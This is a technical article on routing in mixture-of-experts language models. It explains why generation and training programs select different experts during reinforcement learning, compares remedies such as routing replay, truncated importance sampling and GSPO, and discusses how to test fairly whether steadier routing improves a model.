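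## Using the same experts in generation and training during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the program that generates answers and the program that trains on them can choose different experts for the same token because of rounding differences. Freezing the router does not prevent this routing mismatch. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) froze the router of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base during reinforcement learning. The model's performance still collapsed after about 120 steps, so changes in the router's weights were not necessary for the collapse.

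### Why generation and training use different programs

When a model learns from problems with checkable answers, each step of reinforcement learning has four parts:

1. A generation program, such as vLLM or SGLang, writes several answers to each problem.
2. A checker rewards the correct answers. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the program compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem.
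3. A training program, such as Megatron, runs the finished answers through the model again and computes the probability of every token. It then updates the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. The system copies the new weights to the generation program.

Generation and training suit different software. Generation produces one token after another for many texts at once, while training processes all the tokens of a text together and has to keep intermediate values to compute the gradients.

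Both programs load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders. Suppose a program adds 256, 1 and 1 in bfloat16, which can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding from left to right gives 256, because 257 rounds back to 256 both times. Adding the two ones first gives 258. Chips usually keep more digits in running totals, which makes such errors smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

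The order of addition depends on the kernel, the low-level routine that a program uses for each operation. The choice of kernel can change with the hardware and the number of texts in the batch. Texts constantly enter and leave the batch during generation, so even the same program can give different results for the same text. Some systems also generate in an 8-bit format to save time but train in bfloat16, which increases the difference between generation and training results.

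### How a near-tie distorts the update

A small rounding error changes a token's probability only slightly in a dense model, but in a mixture-of-experts model it can change which experts are selected wherever the routing margin is small enough.

Suppose experts B and C are almost tied for second place behind A, and the model runs the top two. The generation program runs A and B and gives the token "7" a probability of 0.30. In the training program, rounding reverses the order of B and C, so A and C run and "7" gets a probability of 0.10. The generation program therefore produces "7" three times as often as the training program would.

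An importance weight corrects for this. Let $\mu$ be a token's probability in the generation program and $\pi$ its probability in the training program. The label "old" marks the weights that generated the answer, and $\theta$ marks the current ones. Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the importance weight into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

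The mismatch factor for "7" is one third. Standard GRPO includes only the staleness factor, which is 1 until the weights change, so it gives the token three times the weight it should have. The update also trains expert C, which did not help produce the answer, and leaves out expert B.

### How often the two programs disagree

Ma and colleagues generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang and then ran the texts through Megatron. About 10% of router decisions differed between the two, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one of the model's 48 layers. Each token needs 384 expert choices, eight in each layer, and on average about six of these changed, which is less than 2%.

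If each router decision had an independent 10% chance of differing, the share of tokens with at least one difference would be

$$1 - 0.9^{48} \approx 99.4\%$$

The measured share is below 99.4%, so the differences must cluster, with many in some tokens and none in others. Variation between layers cannot explain the lower share, because unequal rates with the same average would raise the expected share above 99.4%.

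The pattern across tokens and layers fits this explanation. The digit "0" had 17 changed choices on average, and other digits and mathematical symbols also ranked near the top. Ma and colleagues suggest that hidden states change more sharply during calculation, but they did not test this. The average difference also grew from 0.02 in the first layer to 0.21 in layer 36, then fell in the last few layers. Changed choices in early layers probably caused some of the later ones.

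To measure the effect on the model's predictions, the researchers estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two programs, which is zero when they give identical probabilities. With $r = \pi/\mu$ for each token, the estimate is the average of $r - 1 - \ln r$. They also counted tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two. The table includes the results after replay, a remedy that makes the training program use the generation program's experts:

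| Model | Divergence | With replay | Tokens per million that differ by more than a factor of two | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (dense) | 0.00064 | – | 9 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0015 | 0.00075 | 338 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fine-tuned | 0.0041 | 0.0012 | 2,250 | 216 |
| Mixtral 8×7B, fine-tuned | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 98 | 1 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 17 | 0.7 |

With answers of 10,000 tokens, Qwen3-30B-A3B would have about three tokens with such a large difference per answer, while the dense model would have one such token in every eleven or twelve answers. But a mixture of experts doesn't always have a larger mismatch, since Moonlight's divergence was lower than the dense model's even without replay.

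Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that rounding alone, without any change of experts, accounts for the many small differences between the generation and training programs, while different expert choices greatly amplify the rare large ones. The large differences became more common as the programs chose different experts in more layers.

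The mismatch can grow large during training. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs, the two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens after 60 steps, when the model collapsed. With replay, the share stayed below 0.01%. The rise alone doesn't establish that the mismatch caused the collapse, since a failing model may produce unusual text on which the programs' probabilities differ more.

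### Replaying the recorded experts

Routing replay records which experts ran and makes a later pass use them again. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the recording includes expert $i$ and 0 otherwise. The training program then computes

$$g_i = \frac{m_i\,e^{s_i}}{\sum_j m_j\,e^{s_j}}, \qquad h = \sum_i g_i\,E_i(x)$$

Only $m_i$ comes from the recording. The training program computes the scores $s_i$, the hidden state $x$ and the experts' outputs itself. The gate weights still depend on the current scores, so gradients reach the router and it continues to learn. If the program replayed the gate weights too, the router would get no gradient from the layer's output.

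*Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that with replay, the two programs' hidden states, router scores and later layers can still differ.

The two kinds of replay record expert choices at different times. After generation, many systems run the answers through the training program with the old weights to compute $\pi_{\text{old}}$. This pass is called recomputation. They then split the answers into mini-batches and update the weights after each one.

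| | Generation | Recomputation | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | Selects experts | Selects experts | Select experts |
| Recomputation replay (R2) | Selects experts | Selects and records experts | Use the experts from recomputation |
| Rollout replay (R3) | Selects and records experts | Uses the experts from generation | Use the experts from generation |

Recomputation replay keeps a token's experts fixed while the weights change from one mini-batch to the next, but it does not remove the mismatch with the generation program. If the system updates the weights only once per batch, recomputation replay has no effect. Rollout replay, the method of Ma and colleagues, addresses both problems.

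For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the recording takes 768 bytes per token, or 1/128 of the memory that generation needs for the token's attention data. In Ma and colleagues' test, replay increased the time per token by 3.45%. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for this kind of training, calls the recordings "cheap to replay but expensive to carry". The slowdown depends heavily on how a system moves them. *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports a slowdown of 32% in veRL, the training software Ma and colleagues used, but only 1.9% in its own system, which sends the recordings directly between graphics chips.

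### Runs that collapsed without replay

Ma and colleagues compared GRPO with and without rollout replay. Each mathematics score is the average of four tests, and the software score is the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

| Starting model and task | Updates per batch | Best score without replay | Best score with replay | Collapse without replay |
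|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruction-tuned, mathematics | 8 | 48.84 | 68.05 | Step 120 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruction-tuned, mathematics | 1 | 62.23 | 71.83 | Step 60 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, mathematics | 1 | 61.69 | 70.73 | Step 105 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, tuned on long reasoning, mathematics | 1 | 75.30 | 76.79 | Step 40 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, tuned on long reasoning, mathematics | 1 | 23.55 | 26.43 | Step 100 |
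| Qwen3-30B-A3B, software | 1 | 31.8 | 38.6 | Step 90 |

No run with replay collapsed within 180 steps (250 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite). The pattern across two model families and two kinds of task is strong evidence that replay can keep GRPO from collapsing.

The scores are harder to interpret, because each is the highest that the run reached. The best checkpoint without replay scored 62.23 at step 55, and the best with replay scored 71.83 at step 165. The model with replay had trained three times as long, so the gap doesn't show that it learned more from each step. A longer run also has more checkpoints, so one is more likely to score high by chance. Replay added only 1.5 points for the model tuned on long reasoning, which was already strong, even though the run without replay collapsed at step 40.

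Replay may also allow larger weight updates. In an 8-billion-parameter model that sends each token to one expert, replay made it possible to use high learning rates that had previously made training unstable. However, the developers published no scores for this comparison.

But reducing the mismatch doesn't always improve learning. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B in two systems, each with and without replay. Replay reduced the mismatch in token probabilities by about 38% in both systems, yet all four runs had the same reward curve. The mismatch in these runs was evidently too small to hold back learning.

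### When replay biases learning

Replay also biases training, because it improves a version of the model that uses the recorded experts, while the finished model will choose its own. Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, examined when this bias outweighs the added stability. They started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and tested it on 90 competition problems, with 32 answers to each. To make the mismatch between generation and training large, they generated answers in an 8-bit format and trained in bfloat16. Their experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

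The result depended on how many updates the system made from each batch:

| Updates per batch | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Importance weights alone worked best, and rollout replay brought no gain |
| 2 | Recomputation replay did better than rollout replay |
| 4 or 8 | Rollout replay did better, and recomputation replay did not keep training stable |

Zheng and colleagues suggest an explanation. Recomputation replay doesn't change the experts for the first mini-batch, because the weights are still the same as in recomputation, whereas rollout replay does change them, which introduces a bias. This bias outweighs the benefit of consistent experts when there are few updates, but consistency matters more after many updates because the router has moved further from its earlier choices. The explanation fits the results, but they did not measure the bias directly.

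The finding for a single update appears to contradict Ma and colleagues, whose largest improvements with one update were nearly ten points. Zheng and colleagues point to the shorter runs in that study and its use of bfloat16 for generation, which causes less mismatch than an 8-bit format. Ma and colleagues also used plain GRPO as a baseline, which did not correct for mismatch, whereas Zheng and colleagues' basic algorithm already included importance weights. When Zheng and colleagues removed those weights, training collapsed quickly even with rollout replay.

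Ma and colleagues' experiments partly support this reading. When they added replay to a version of GRPO that already corrected for mismatch, the base model's score hardly changed (69.22 without replay and 69.17 with it). But the instruction-tuned model improved from 66.24 to 70.14, and without replay it collapsed at step 105 despite the correction.

### Correcting the weight of each token

The correction in those runs was truncated importance sampling. It leaves the experts as they are and multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

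$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}},\ C\right)$$

where the cap $C$ is often 2. In the example of the token "7", the ratio of one third is below the cap, so the method makes the full correction. The cap matters for tokens that the generation program considered unlikely and the training program considers likely. A few such tokens can otherwise dominate an update. For one trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated that uncapped weights made their upper limit on the error of an update more than 20 times as high as with no correction. A related method, IcePop, drops tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed range.

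A fixed cap treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. Yu and colleagues write the ratio as

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $p$ is the token's probability in the training program and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Suppose $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$. The ratio is 1.2 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 2.8 for one with a probability of 0.1. A cap of 2 affects only the second token, although the programs disagree equally about both.

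Their method, calibrated importance sampling, uses a cap of $1 + \lambda(1-p)$ instead. With $\lambda = 1$, this gives caps of 1.1 and 1.9 for the two tokens. The method had the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks for each of three mixture-of-experts models.

No method based only on token probabilities can detect every change of experts. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two experts that produce the same output for a token. Swapping them leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but the update trains a different expert.

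### Ratios for whole answers and penalties on router changes

GSPO, an algorithm from the Qwen team, replaces the separate staleness ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}\right)^{1/T}$$

where $y_t$ is token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens. If one token in 10,000 has a ratio of 3 and all the others have a ratio of 1, the combined ratio is only 1.0001. An isolated change of expert therefore has little influence on the weight of the answer. But the formula compares two probabilities from the training program, so it doesn't correct the mismatch with generation. With one update per batch, the ratio is always 1.

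In Ma and colleagues' test with eight updates per batch, GSPO scored 66.76, well above plain GRPO (48.84) but below GRPO with replay (68.05) and GSPO with replay (69.00). GSPO did not collapse in that test, but it did at step 90 in a different one, which used the model tuned on long reasoning and four updates per batch.

RSPO and similar methods reduce a token's weight when the router has changed. Peng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *PADD*, use this version:

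$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\; e^{-\lambda\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \lVert G_\theta(x_t) - G_{\text{old}}(x_t)\rVert$$

$G$ is the list of the router's softmax probabilities. The penalty applies only to answers that scored below the average for their problem. With $\lambda = 1$ and a router shift of 0.5, a token in one of these answers keeps 61% of its weight.

Whether the experts change depends on the routing margin as well as the router shift. The formula compares old and current weights rather than two programs, so it mainly remedies fluctuation during the updates.

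Peng and colleagues compared several methods on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.9 | 37.2 |
| GRPO | 71.4 | 46.8 |
| GSPO | 76.3 | 53.2 |
| RSPO | 77.2 | 54.3 |

RSPO beats GSPO by about one point on each model, a small margin compared with their leads over GRPO. *PADD* itself scored higher still, but it also learned from a second model, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the router penalty.

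### Making the arithmetic agree

A system can also reduce the rounding differences themselves. The 16-bit format FP16 keeps 11 significant binary digits, three more than bfloat16, so its rounding errors are about eight times smaller. If router scores are spread evenly near ties, this should make swaps about eight times rarer. But FP16 covers a much narrower range of numbers. The developers of the 8-billion-parameter model tried FP16 but went back to bfloat16. They combined replay with float32 for a few sensitive operations in both programs, including the router's softmax.

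Special kernels give exactly the same result however a program groups its texts or divides the work between chips. If the generation and training programs use matching kernels and number formats, they select the same experts whenever they have the same weights and input. This removes the mismatch without biasing what the model learns. But Zheng and colleagues note that developers often switch these kernels off because they slow down generation. A system that generates in 8 bits and trains in 16 also cannot get identical results.

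Exact arithmetic also doesn't help when the weights have changed since generation. This matters more when systems make more updates from each batch or generate new answers while training is running.

### Replay compared with other corrections

Jin and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied Kimi K3's load balancing) compared replay with truncated weights and with a filter of their own. For each answer $y$, their filter measures how differently the two programs used the experts:

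$$D(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|u^{\text{gen}}_{l,i} - u^{\text{train}}_{l,i}\big|$$

$L$ is the number of layers, and $u_{l,i}$ is the share of the answer's selections in layer $l$ that went to expert $i$. The filter compares only answers of similar length and discards the 8% with the largest differences. The training program selects its own experts for the remaining answers. Like other comparisons of totals, the filter doesn't detect when tokens swap experts with each other.

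The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on batches of 2,048 answers, again with 8-bit generation and 16-bit training. They varied the number of updates per batch and also ran a version in which generation and training continued independently. The table shows each method's best accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems:

| Updates per batch | GRPO | With replay | With truncated weights | With truncated weights and filter |
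|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2 | 65.4 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| 4 | 50.8 | 57.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| 16 | 40.0 | 48.7 | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| Generation and training independent | 50.7 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 59.6 |

Truncated weights beat replay in every row, and by 14 points with 16 updates. But with independent generation, replay scored 68.7 on AIME 2024, while truncated weights scored 65.0 alone and 71.2 with the filter added. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, replay with 16 updates scored 53.1, below plain GRPO's 61.1.

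Jin and colleagues attribute replay's weakness to biased gradients. If the generation program selected expert B but the current router would select expert C, replay gives C no gradient from that token, even if training C on it would have been useful. They prove that this can change the update, but they don't show that it caused the lower scores. Another explanation is that they ran replay without importance weights, which Zheng and colleagues had found essential with 8-bit generation. Running replay with importance weights would give a fairer comparison.

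The evidence for the filter is also incomplete. No run discards 8% of answers at random, or by the mismatch in their token probabilities, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain depends on measuring the experts. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. With 32 answers to each of 30 problems, random variation in the answers alone gives a standard error of up to 1.6 points, and variation between training runs would add to it.

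### Replay with older weights

Recorded expert choices become less suitable as the router changes. *PR2* (2026) warns that replay may keep gradients from reaching experts that later router updates would activate, and proposes replaying a prediction of the router's next choices instead. But old recordings don't always ruin training. In *Stale but Stable*, replay combined with GSPO scored 34.00 at a lag of 1 between generation and training, and 33.13 at a lag of 8.

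A further difficulty arises when the weights change partway through an answer. The generation program usually reprocesses the first part with the new weights before it continues. No single recording of expert choices then fits the whole answer, because the tokens in the first part were generated with the old expert choices, while those in the second part depend on the first part as reprocessed with the new expert choices.

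Ma and colleagues describe three ways to keep the experts consistent. The training program can process the two parts separately, each with its own recording, but it must then run the first part twice. The generation program can replay the old expert choices when it processes the first part again, which requires more complex software. Or it can keep the old attention data and skip the second processing. This is the simplest option and saves computation, but the model then uses its new weights to continue from outdated hidden states, which may make the rest of the answer worse.

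## Judging whether steadier routing made a better model

Replay in reinforcement learning sometimes made two programs agree more closely without improving the rewards. Similarly, any remedy for unstable routing can make the choice of experts steadier without making the layer's output steadier or the model more accurate for the same computation. None of these three results guarantees the others, so each needs its own measurement.

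### Steady choices can be poor ones

When Yoon and colleagues compared a router's expert sets with 32 alternatives per token, the poor choices were concentrated on tokens that were hard to predict. To draw each alternative, they added random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-scoring experts and kept the top eight, so every set cost the same to run. The table groups the tokens by the average probability that the alternatives gave to the correct next token in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B:

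| | Above 90% | 50% to 90% | At most 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's set was the best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability with the router's set | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best set | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

A set of experts picked at random would be the best of 33 about 3% of the time. The router picked the best set far more often than that on easy tokens, where the choice hardly matters, and less often on the others. The gap on the hardest tokens was smaller in earlier layers, at 11.4 points in the first and 12.8 in a middle one. In the last layers of three other models, it was between 11.8 and 24.9 points.

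The probabilities for the router's sets were still close to the average of the alternatives, and on the hardest tokens the router's sets were among the best ten 36.7% of the time, compared with 30% by chance. The noise scatters the alternatives around the router's choice, which may explain why that choice was so rarely the best.

To test whether a router can learn to pick better sets, the researchers retrained only the last layer's router, which has less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. On competition problems, the chance of at least one correct answer in a given number of attempts rose slightly for both models. On text from the original model, the retrained router picked the best set for 1.9% of the hardest tokens, up from 0.6%. However, the average probability of the correct token in this group fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, perhaps partly because the group's membership changed. Retraining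 can therefore correct some of the poor choices, but this method left most of the gap.

Freezing such a router would make its choices more repeatable, but it would also make the poor ones permanent. Hash routing is the extreme case, since it is perfectly stable but ignores context. During ordinary training the router can still change, though poor choices aren't reliably corrected because the loss is never computed for the alternatives.

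### Steadier routing in a worse model

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained models on a fixed number of tokens and varied how often the same data came up again. Their smallest models, with about 80 million active parameters, processed 1.6 billion tokens. With 32 repetitions, only 50 million of those were different. The table shows the average loss on 11 collections of held-out text, over five runs:

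| Model | No repetition | 32 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4.81 | 5.48 |
| 64 experts, 4 active | 4.46 | 6.32 |

The experts improved the model when the data was fresh but made it worse when the data was repeated. With repetition, the sparse model's training loss fell from 4.26 to 3.17 while its held-out loss rose, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

The researchers also measured the share of held-out tokens that kept the same top expert from one checkpoint to the next, 200 steps later. This share was 60% after a tenth of training and above 95% at the end. More repetition raised the final share slightly, up to roughly 16 to 32 repetitions, but the models trained with more repetition also overfitted more. Choosing a model by this share alone would therefore have favored overfitting.

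Steadier routing may not have caused the overfitting, since dense models have no router and overfit too. Jha and colleagues suggest that a settled router makes it worse by repeatedly sending each expert the same small share of the data. Consistent with this, experts became harder to replace. With 128 experts per layer, removing one raised the loss 2.3 times as much after 32 repetitions as without repetition. Dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, greatly reduced the overfitting. However, the paper contradicts itself on whether dropout made routing more or less steady, so it remains unclear how much the router contributed.

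Jha and colleagues' finding that sparse models deteriorate from about four repetitions of the training data also casts doubt on some earlier comparisons. The tests of similarity-aware routing and SmoothSMoE trained small models on the same Wikipedia articles for 60 and 80 epochs. A new router could score better in such a test because it overfits less, and that advantage might disappear on fresh data.

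Steadier routing and better results can also occur together. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports better performance from a design that raised the overlap between a token's experts in neighbouring layers from about 48% to 79%. But this overlap doesn't measure whether a token keeps the same experts when the input changes slightly.

### Steadier choices with equally unsteady outputs

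In an invented example, a layer has eight active experts, and an engineer runs a noise test on 1,000 tokens before and after applying a remedy. Each affected token swaps one expert. Swapping near-duplicate experts changes the layer's output by 0.01%, while swapping dissimilar ones changes it by 20%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that swap near-duplicates | 675 | 0 |
| Tokens that swap dissimilar experts | 225 | 225 |
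| Tokens with no swap | 100 | 775 |
| Average Jaccard overlap | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Average change in output | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The remedy removed three quarters of the expert swaps, but only the harmless ones, so the output is as unsteady as before even though the overlap looks much better.

Real models are unlikely to divide so neatly. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, studied models made by merging the weights of several specialised versions. (They are not the group that compared tokens with similar hidden states.) In six tests, merging changed between 26.5% and 54.3% of expert selections. The researchers then ran the merged layer twice on the same hidden state, once with the old selection and once with the new. Even the most similar pair of swapped experts had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.10, so the experts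 were not near-duplicates. But the layer's whole outputs had average similarities of 0.90 to 0.98.

Part of that similarity comes from experts that appear in both selections. Random selections with the same overlap and gate weights scored 0.11 to 0.15 lower, so shared experts cannot explain all of it.

A cosine of 0.90 is less reassuring than it sounds. If two outputs have the same length, the relative change between them is

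$$r = \sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$$

which is 45% at a cosine of 0.90 and 20% at 0.98. *HDA-MoE* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.949 in four models after replacing a selected expert, other than the top one, with an unselected one. By the same formula, that is a change of about 32%.

How much such a change matters depends on the layer. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports that removing seven of OLMoE's eight active experts from one early or middle layer raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, while removing seven from the last layer raised it by 0.431. In *UniPool*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) replaced the router of one layer in the second half of a model with random selection, and average accuracy fell by only 1.0 to 1.6 points in three large models. Both experiments disturbed one layer at a time, so they don't show what happens when every layer is unstable.

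The most direct test of harm is to restore the old choices and see whether the model improves. When Wang and colleagues did this, the size of the routing change predicted which tokens would benefit little or no better than guessing, scoring 0.47 to 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The change in accuracy on science questions ranged from −1.6 to +1.2 points, which is within the uncertainty. To check that the test could detect real damage, they scrambled the routers in four of OLMoE's 16 layers. Restoring the original choices then recovered 12.5 to 14.8 points.

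### What testbeds and router ensembles measure

Small experiments often fail to separate good routers from bad ones. The eight-language testbed of Falke and colleagues addresses this with two measures. Let $f_i$ be the share of selections that go to expert $i$, and $f_i^d$ the part of that share that comes from language $d$:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max_d f_i^d}{f_i}, \qquad \text{utilisation} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\!\left(f_i, \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

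Suppose expert A receives 40 German and 10 Thai tokens, and expert B receives 10 German and 40 Thai tokens. Purity is 0.8 and utilisation is 1. If A received all 100 tokens, utilisation would fall to 0.5.

Across the 98 configurations, a combination of the two measures had a rank correlation of −0.80 with validation loss, so models with specialised and well-used experts usually predicted text better. When the researchers trained the same configurations on Dolma3, an ordinary mix of training text, the correlation was only −0.28. They attribute the weaker correlation to noise and to the uneven mix of subjects in ordinary text. A small test on such text could therefore easily rank routers in the wrong order.

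Purity measures specialisation, not stability. If six experts served only German and each token used four of them, German tokens could switch among the six without lowering purity. The best balance also varied with the design, and the models with the lowest loss used their experts less evenly when the experts were smaller and more numerous.

Ensembles of routers give a different view, because they can benefit from disagreement. Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, averaged the weights proposed by up to 32 routers in small networks that run all their experts. For squared error, with $L$ routers, target $y$, final prediction $\hat y$ and $\hat y^{(l)}$ for the prediction that router $l$ would give alone,

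$$(\hat y - y)^2 = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}(\hat y^{(l)} - y)^2 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}(\hat y^{(l)} - \hat y)^2$$

If two routers lead to predictions of 8 and 12 and the right answer is 11, the average squared error of the predictions is 5. Averaging the predictions gives 10, which has a squared error of 1. The reduction of 4 equals the variance of the two predictions, which measures how much they disagree.

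Adding routers lowered the loss by up to about 10% on three of four tasks, with little further gain beyond 16. The individual experts became less accurate but more varied. Equal weights for all experts, which are perfectly stable because they ignore the input, did worse than a single learned router on every task. Veselý and Jitaru did not test how the weights respond to small changes in the input, so the gain is not evidence for steadier routing. The additional routers also used more computation, which the comparison did not control for.

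### Designing a fair test

A fair comparison requires equal computation, so both models should run the same number of experts per token in training and in use. SmoothSMoE's extra half expert, for example, could account for a good part of that method's gain. If a remedy uses more experts for part of the training, the ordinary router should get the same number on the same schedule.

Both routers also need the same number of trial runs for tuning settings such as the learning rate. They should balance their load over the same number of sequences, since that number can matter more than the balancing method.

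A frozen router is a useful control, because it separates the effect of consistency from that of a good choice. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, trained models with 76 to 85 million parameters on Wikipedia text. Their cosine routers score by direction. The figure for the small one is an average of three runs, and the others come from single runs:

| Model | Perplexity |
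|---|---|
| Linear router | 32.76 |
| Cosine router with as many router parameters | 33.14 |
| Small cosine router | 34.22 |
| Dense model with the same active computation | 34.49 |
| Frozen random router | 35.03 |
| Fixed choice by position | 36.04 |

Here the frozen router did worse than a dense model, whereas in the experiments by Mohamud and colleagues it did about as well as a learned one. The experts in this study were unusually small, with one hidden unit each, which may explain the difference. Because the result varies so much between designs, each new remedy needs its own control. The table also shows why comparisons should match router size, since enlarging the cosine router closed 67% of the gap between the best small cosine run (33.93) and the linear router.

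A remedy that freezes what the model has learned partway through training needs a further control. Huang and colleagues let all layers share their experts for 2,000 steps and then assigned each expert permanently to one layer. Test loss was 1.932 for an ordinary model, 1.904 when the assignment followed the layers' learned preferences, and 1.917 when it was random. About half the gain therefore came from the shared phase and did not depend on the assignment. The equivalent control for a router would be to freeze the ordinary router at the same step as the new one.

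The number of runs needed to detect a difference in accuracy depends on how much accuracy varies between runs. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026), in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, repaired a collapsed router in a small emotion classifier, which raised the average number of experts in effective use from 1.9 to 3.3 out of seven. Average accuracy over six seeds (random starting points for training) rose from 66.5% to 67.8%, but the original version's accuracy ranged from 58.2% to 71.6% depending on the seed. With that much variation, each version would need about 200 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.3 points.

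Loss varies much less between seeds on ordinary text than on benchmark questions. In Jha and colleagues' experiments without repeated data, the sparse model's loss had a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.01 on ordinary text and 0.10 on benchmark questions. A few seeds can therefore confirm a modest improvement in loss on ordinary text, but confirming a small gain on benchmarks takes many more.

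For each version, the engineer should report the overlap between selections and the change in the layer's output, using the same tokens and several noise levels. The engineer should also report the change in the final token probabilities, because a large change in a layer's output affects them more at some layers than at others.

Finally, the test should match the model size, number of experts and amount of fresh data that the remedy is intended for. If that is too expensive, tests at several smaller sizes can at least show whether the gain shrinks as models grow. Huang and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary model at five sizes, from 182 million to 1.5 billion active parameters. Their method lowered the loss by 0.024 to 0.037, and the improvement did not shrink steadily with size.
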